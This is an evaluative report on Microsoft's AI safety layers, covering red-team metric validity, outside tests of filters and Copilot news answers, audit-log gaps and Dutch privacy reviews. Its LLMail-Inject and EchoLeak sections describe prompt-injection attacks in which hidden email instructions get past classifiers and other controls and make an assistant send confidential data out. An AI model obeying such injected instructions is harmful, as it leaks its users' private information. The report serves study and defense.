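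This is a serious amount of work, and it would be hard to run a safety program without it. But the counts don't measure whether the safeguards worked or how often a review delayed or stopped a release. The transparency report, the Cowork card and the three image-model cards contain no block rates, error rates or figures for a system with one layer removed. The MAI-Image tests came closest, because the team tried the model with its filters off and then on. That is the right experiment to find out what a layer contributes, but Microsoft described the results only in words.

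Microsoft may have good reasons to be cautious about publishing safety results. Detailed results could help attackers, but an overall block rate would help them little, and Microsoft's researchers have published detection rates for its injection classifiers. A stronger reason is that safety figures are easy to misread, as some of the company's researchers have argued.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. Red teams often use this rate to claim that one system is safer than another or that a repair has worked. The researchers, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, set two conditions for such a comparison: the two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must be a valid measurement of its quantity. They liken a failure of the first condition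 to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

Red teams can make this mistake by counting successes differently. Suppose an attack on a system works on 10% of attempts. A team that tries each prompt once will report a success rate of about 10%. A team that tries each prompt ten times independently, and counts the prompt as a success if any attempt works, will report about 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

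The second condition often fails because of the judge, which may be a person, a simple text search or another AI model. Suppose 1% of a system's answers are harmful, and the judge catches all of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The measured rate of harmful answers will be about 6%, and most of the "successful" attacks will be the judge's mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues also warn against a definition of harm that is precise but useless, such as counting any answer that contains the word "hibiscus" as harmful.

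By these standards, Microsoft's statement that red-team findings on MAI-Image-2 "decreased significantly" is weak evidence. If the testers repeated their old attacks after the developers had fixed those weaknesses, a drop was almost certain. If they tried new attacks, the drop depends partly on how hard they tried. Microsoft acknowledged in the 2026 report that its researchers had found "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in evaluations by AI judges, and that such methods can lead to unreliable conclusions about safety. This criticism also applies to Cowork, because Microsoft used AI judges in its safety tests.

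Microsoft responded with a testing tool called ASSERT (Adaptive Spec-driven Scoring for Evaluation and Regression Testing), which it released as open source in June 2026. A developer starts with a written rule, such as "never send a file outside the company without approval". ASSERT breaks the rule down into a list of specific behaviors that people can inspect, generates test cases for them, runs the tests on the model or agent, and scores the results against the rule. Developers can run the tests before release and repeat them on the live system. ASSERT keeps versions of the test data and scoring methods, so an auditor can rerun the same evaluation.

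This should help most with the first condition, because the developer has to define a failure before counting failures, and two teams can check whether they tested the same thing. It doesn't help if the rule being tested is badly chosen. If an AI model does the scoring, people still need to compare its labels with their own, as Microsoft did for Bing in 2023. Microsoft's report presents ASSERT mainly as a tool for other developers and includes no ASSERT scores for Cowork or the image models.

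## What have outside tests and reviewers found?

Microsoft has published few safety figures for its finished products, which makes outside tests more important. Outsiders have tested one of Microsoft's hate-speech filters, Copilot's answers about elections and the news, its resistance to hidden instructions, and the records it keeps. Dutch public bodies have reviewed how Microsoft 365 Copilot handles personal data. Each study covers a single layer, product or kind of risk, so none measures what the four layers achieve together.

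Limited access is part of the reason outsiders struggle to test Microsoft's safety layers separately. They can usually send Copilot a question and read the answer, but they can't switch off one layer to see what changes. If Copilot refuses, the refusal could come from the model's training, a classifier or the system message. According to *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, the chief executive of Microsoft AI told the BBC that a consensus has formed in favor of safety audits by independent people who can examine a company's systems. Such an auditor could repeat Microsoft's MAI-Image-1 experiment, with filters off and then on, and publish the numbers.

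### A hate-speech filter

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. The Microsoft service they tested was Azure Content Moderator 1.0. Its error rates show how hard moderation is, but because it is an older product than Azure AI Content Safety, they don't apply to the filters that Microsoft's customers use today.

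The researchers used four collections of text, each split evenly between hateful and harmless examples.

| Test texts | Hate speech that Microsoft's service missed | Harmless text that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments: longer comments, explicit hate | 28.1% | 20.4% |
| HateXplain: short texts, explicit hate | 10.3% | 61.2% |
| SBIC: stereotypes and implied hate | 42% | 32% |
| ToxiGen: implied hate, partly machine-written | 63.9% | 16.4% |

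Some competitors did much better on some of the tests. Amazon's service missed 8.1% of the hate speech in Civil Comments and wrongly flagged 7.5% of the harmless text. But Microsoft was not alone in flagging too much. All five services flagged at least 41% of the harmless texts in HateXplain.

The team also examined a sample of the mistakes and found that the services relied heavily on words that name a group. Neutral sentences that mentioned a group, such as gay people or Muslims, made up 27% of the false alarms from Microsoft's service in the sample. Implied hate made up 28% of its misses. A filter like this can silence the people it is supposed to protect while letting through insults that avoid the obvious words. On one measure, where 50% is no better than guessing, Microsoft's service scored 49% on ToxiGen texts about LGBTQIA+ people, and OpenAI's scored 86%.

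False alarms would be a bigger problem in practice than the table suggests, because most real messages are harmless. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are hateful, and the filter has the same error rates as on Civil Comments. It would catch about 72 of the hateful messages and wrongly flag about 2,020 of the others, so only about 3% of the flagged messages would be hateful. A company could make the filter less strict to reduce false alarms, but the filter would then miss more hate speech. Hartmann and colleagues suspected that badly set thresholds caused some of the errors and asked providers for better guidance on choosing them. Microsoft's current pages, which have reversed threshold labels, still need better guidance.

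### Election questions in different languages

A safeguard can also work well in one language and poorly in another. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) reports how often Copilot's moderation blocked answers to questions about elections. For EU elections, the average rate was 93% in English and 23% in Greek. For US elections, it was 96% in English and 20% in German. In a related test that varied the election keywords, Dutch prompts triggered moderation 39% of the time for EU elections and 74% for US elections.

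These rates measure consistency, not how many answers were false. A high rate isn't necessarily good, since a safeguard that stops nearly every election question will also stop many reasonable ones. But according to the paper, Microsoft had recognized moderation as the solution to election misinformation. If so, Greek speakers were getting far less of that solution than English speakers. Copilot has changed a great deal since, so these figures are best treated as history, but they are still a good reason for developers to test filters in every language their customers use.

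### Answers about the news

The largest outside test of Copilot's everyday answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, broadcasters from 22 organizations in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants, in 14 languages. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", and were not chosen to provoke errors. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Journalists then rated the answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They counted an accuracy issue as "significant" if the error could materially mislead the reader.

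Copilot gave 675 answers, and 37% had at least one significant issue. The EBU published counts for each assistant, which show where the problems were.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Factual accuracy | Sourcing | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 37% | 18% | 15% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 20% | 24% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 16% | 15% | 10% |
| Gemini | 76% | 14% | 72% | 13% |

The sourcing column is the closest to grounding because it covers whether the cited pages support the answer, and Copilot was among the best on it. Its weak point was context, as nearly a quarter of its answers left out information or perspectives that a non-expert would need, about twice the rate of the other assistants. Copilot could therefore follow its sources fairly well and still mislead people.

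Copilot made significant factual errors in 18% of its answers, and citations can help readers catch them only if they open the links. Separate BBC research found that just over a third of UK adults completely trust AI to summarize information accurately. Microsoft's user experience layer is meant to reduce this overreliance.

The broadcasters have an interest in the result, because AI assistants compete with them for readers and use their work. They also temporarily lifted the technical blocks that normally keep assistants off their sites, which probably helped the assistants. But they published their method in detail and checked every rating of "significant". The results seem a fair measure of how the free Copilot handled news in mid-2025, though they can't be applied to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works from an organization's own files.

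The four assistants may have improved since the BBC's earlier study. In a comparison using only the BBC's ratings, the share of answers with significant issues across all four fell from 51% in that study to 37%. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) repeated the EBU's figures, by then a year old, in its coverage of an EBU event in Geneva.

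Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported on a more recent test that included Bing. NPR, the US public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots did well, failing to challenge the false story in only 12 of 180 answers. The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse. Bing showed a summary for fewer than half of the questions, and most of those summaries failed, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. Google showed one for all but three questions and got most of them right.

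Microsoft replied that its AI responses are grounded in search results, and it encouraged users to check the sources. This fairly describes two of the layers, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because an answer grounded in search results that repeat a false story will repeat it too. The sample included at most 14 summaries from Bing, so the exact failure rate means little, but Google's results suggest that a search company can do better with the same questions.

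### One defense or several?

LLMail-Inject, the email contest, came closest to testing layers together. Microsoft employees helped run it and write the paper, so it wasn't fully independent, but hundreds of outsiders carried out the attacks. They knew in general how each defense worked, received feedback on every attempt and faced no penalty for failing.

The contest included defenses from three of the four layers. At the model layer, GPT-4o-mini had been trained to give some instructions priority over others. Spotlighting belongs to the system message and grounding layer, and Microsoft's text classifier, TaskTracker and an LLM judge belong to the safety system layer. The contest left out the user experience layer because the simulated assistant sent email without asking anyone for approval.

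In the hardest task, teams had to make the assistant find a confidential figure in one email and send it to an outsider. The table shows the share of teams that eventually succeeded against GPT-4o-mini.

| Defense | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's text classifier | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% |
| TaskTracker | 44% |
| LLM judge | 32% |
| All of them together | 17% |

Combining the defenses cut attackers' success rate to roughly half of what it was against the best single defense. About one team in six still got through, which would be a poor result for a company with valuable secrets. Fewer than 1% of all submissions in the main phase succeeded, but an attacker can keep trying. On average, teams that beat the text classifier failed about 89 times first, and those that beat the LLM judge failed about 506 times. An automated attack can continue through that many failures, even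 if a person might give up.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also found a reason why a filter and a model can work better together than separately. About 19% of the emails that the detectors flagged made the assistant call its email tool, compared with only 4% of those they didn't flag. Attackers apparently had to disguise their instructions to get past a detector, which made the model less likely to follow them. The unflagged emails must also include weak attempts that would never have worked, which may explain some of the gap.

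The organizers improved the defenses and held another phase in March and April 2025, in which nobody beat the full combination of defenses protecting GPT-4o-mini. The organizers changed several defenses at once and used only two of the four original tasks, so it isn't clear which change made the difference. Microsoft's classifier alone didn't become more reliable. Its newer version caught 68% of the attacks from the main phase and 49% of those from the later one, while the LLM judge caught 96.5% of the later attacks.

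Adding more detectors brought smaller gains once a good one was in place. On the main phase's attacks, the LLM judge alone missed 0.6%, or about 150 of roughly 25,000. Adding the text classifier and two versions of TaskTracker cut this to 0.2%, or about 50. Whether that is worth the extra cost and delay depends on what the assistant can do, but it probably is for one that can send contracts to strangers.

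### EchoLeak

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it named EchoLeak. An outsider could have emailed an employee hidden instructions that made Copilot send private information out of the company. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft rated the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) critical.

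EchoLeak got past several safeguards. Microsoft's classifiers for indirect prompt injection didn't recognize the email as an attack. Copilot's controls for removing unsafe links and images didn't stop the data from leaving, and neither did its Content Security Policy, a set of rules about which outside addresses a web page may contact. The last two failures are the most worrying because those controls are deterministic and should work whatever the model does, but such controls block only the routes their designers thought of.

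The user experience layer couldn't help much either. Copilot didn't ask for approval before the data left, so even a careful employee had nothing to review.

Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. It said that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The severity score of 9.3 out of 10 measures how bad an attack could have been, not how often Copilot's layers fail. But EchoLeak showed that a single email could get past several of those layers in a product that companies were already using.

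### Gaps in the audit log

In July 2025 Zack Korman of Pistachio, a security training company, noticed that Copilot sometimes summarized a file without leaving the usual entry in the Microsoft 365 audit log. Companies need these records to investigate when safeguards fail. An employee could have exploited the missing entries to read confidential files unnoticed. Entries could also go missing by accident, which is how Korman found the problem. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman wrote that the chief technology officer of Zenity, another security company, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

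Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It didn't plan to tell customers or assign a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw. heise online's *AI assistant* also reported that Microsoft had not informed the people affected. Microsoft first explained that it assigns these numbers when customers have to take action. That is hard to reconcile with EchoLeak, which got a number although customers didn't have to do anything. Microsoft then said that the flaw was not "critical". Korman accepted that this was consistent with Microsoft's policy but disagreed with the policy.

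Korman has the better argument. The repair fixed future records but couldn't restore the missing ones. A hospital that relies on the log to show who opened patients' files would want to be told that entries from before August 2025 may be incomplete, so that it can take that into account.

A similar problem appeared in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes four kinds of administrative change that were not logged in late August and September 2025, although Microsoft had documented that they would be. They included removing an agent's sign-in requirement and turning off the logging of its conversations. Someone with permission to edit an agent could have opened it to anonymous users without leaving the security team a record of the change.

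Microsoft again rated the problem "important" and fixed it by early October. Datadog confirmed that all four kinds of change were appearing in the log. In November, it found that two were missing again, at least some of the time. Microsoft worked on another fix, but in March 2026 it said its engineers could not reproduce the problem. Datadog sells software that analyzes logs, so it benefits from drawing attention to gaps like these. But its account of the exchange is detailed and gives dates, and Microsoft had confirmed the original fault.

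Logging is outside the four layers, so a customer who follows the scheme carefully could still have an incomplete record of what its agents did. That would make it harder to learn from a failure in any layer.

### The Dutch data protection reviews

SURF, the IT cooperative for Dutch education and research, reviewed Microsoft 365 Copilot with the Dutch government's office for negotiating with large software suppliers. They used a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which examines what a system does with personal data and how that could harm people. The assessment doesn't measure how often a filter catches violent text or a hidden instruction, but it can put pressure on Microsoft in a way that a research paper can't, because its readers decide whether to buy the product.

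In December 2024, the assessment identified four high risks, and SURF advised schools not to use Copilot for the time being (PONT Data&Privacy, *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now*, 2024). De Ranitz, Microsoft's public sector lead, responded in *Microsoft Update* that the assessment was general and meant to help individual institutions assess their own uses of personal data.

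After long negotiations with Microsoft, SURF lowered two of the four high risks to medium on 11 September 2025, according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*. Privacy Company, the consultancy that carried out the assessment, counted two medium risks, nine low risks and no high ones. Its *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) described the result as "amber lights". The update covered only the paid education licenses that let Copilot read an institution's internal documents, not the free Copilot that the broadcasters tested.

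The two bodies reassessed Copilot again in 2026. On 27 May, de Ranitz wrote in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* that their recommendation had not changed, that schools and government organizations could continue to use Copilot responsibly, and that the four original high risks "have now been mitigated or reduced". This is Microsoft's summary of their review, and a reduced risk may still be a medium one. But the change since 2024 is substantial, and it happened because a large group of customers raised specific objections and checked how Microsoft responded.
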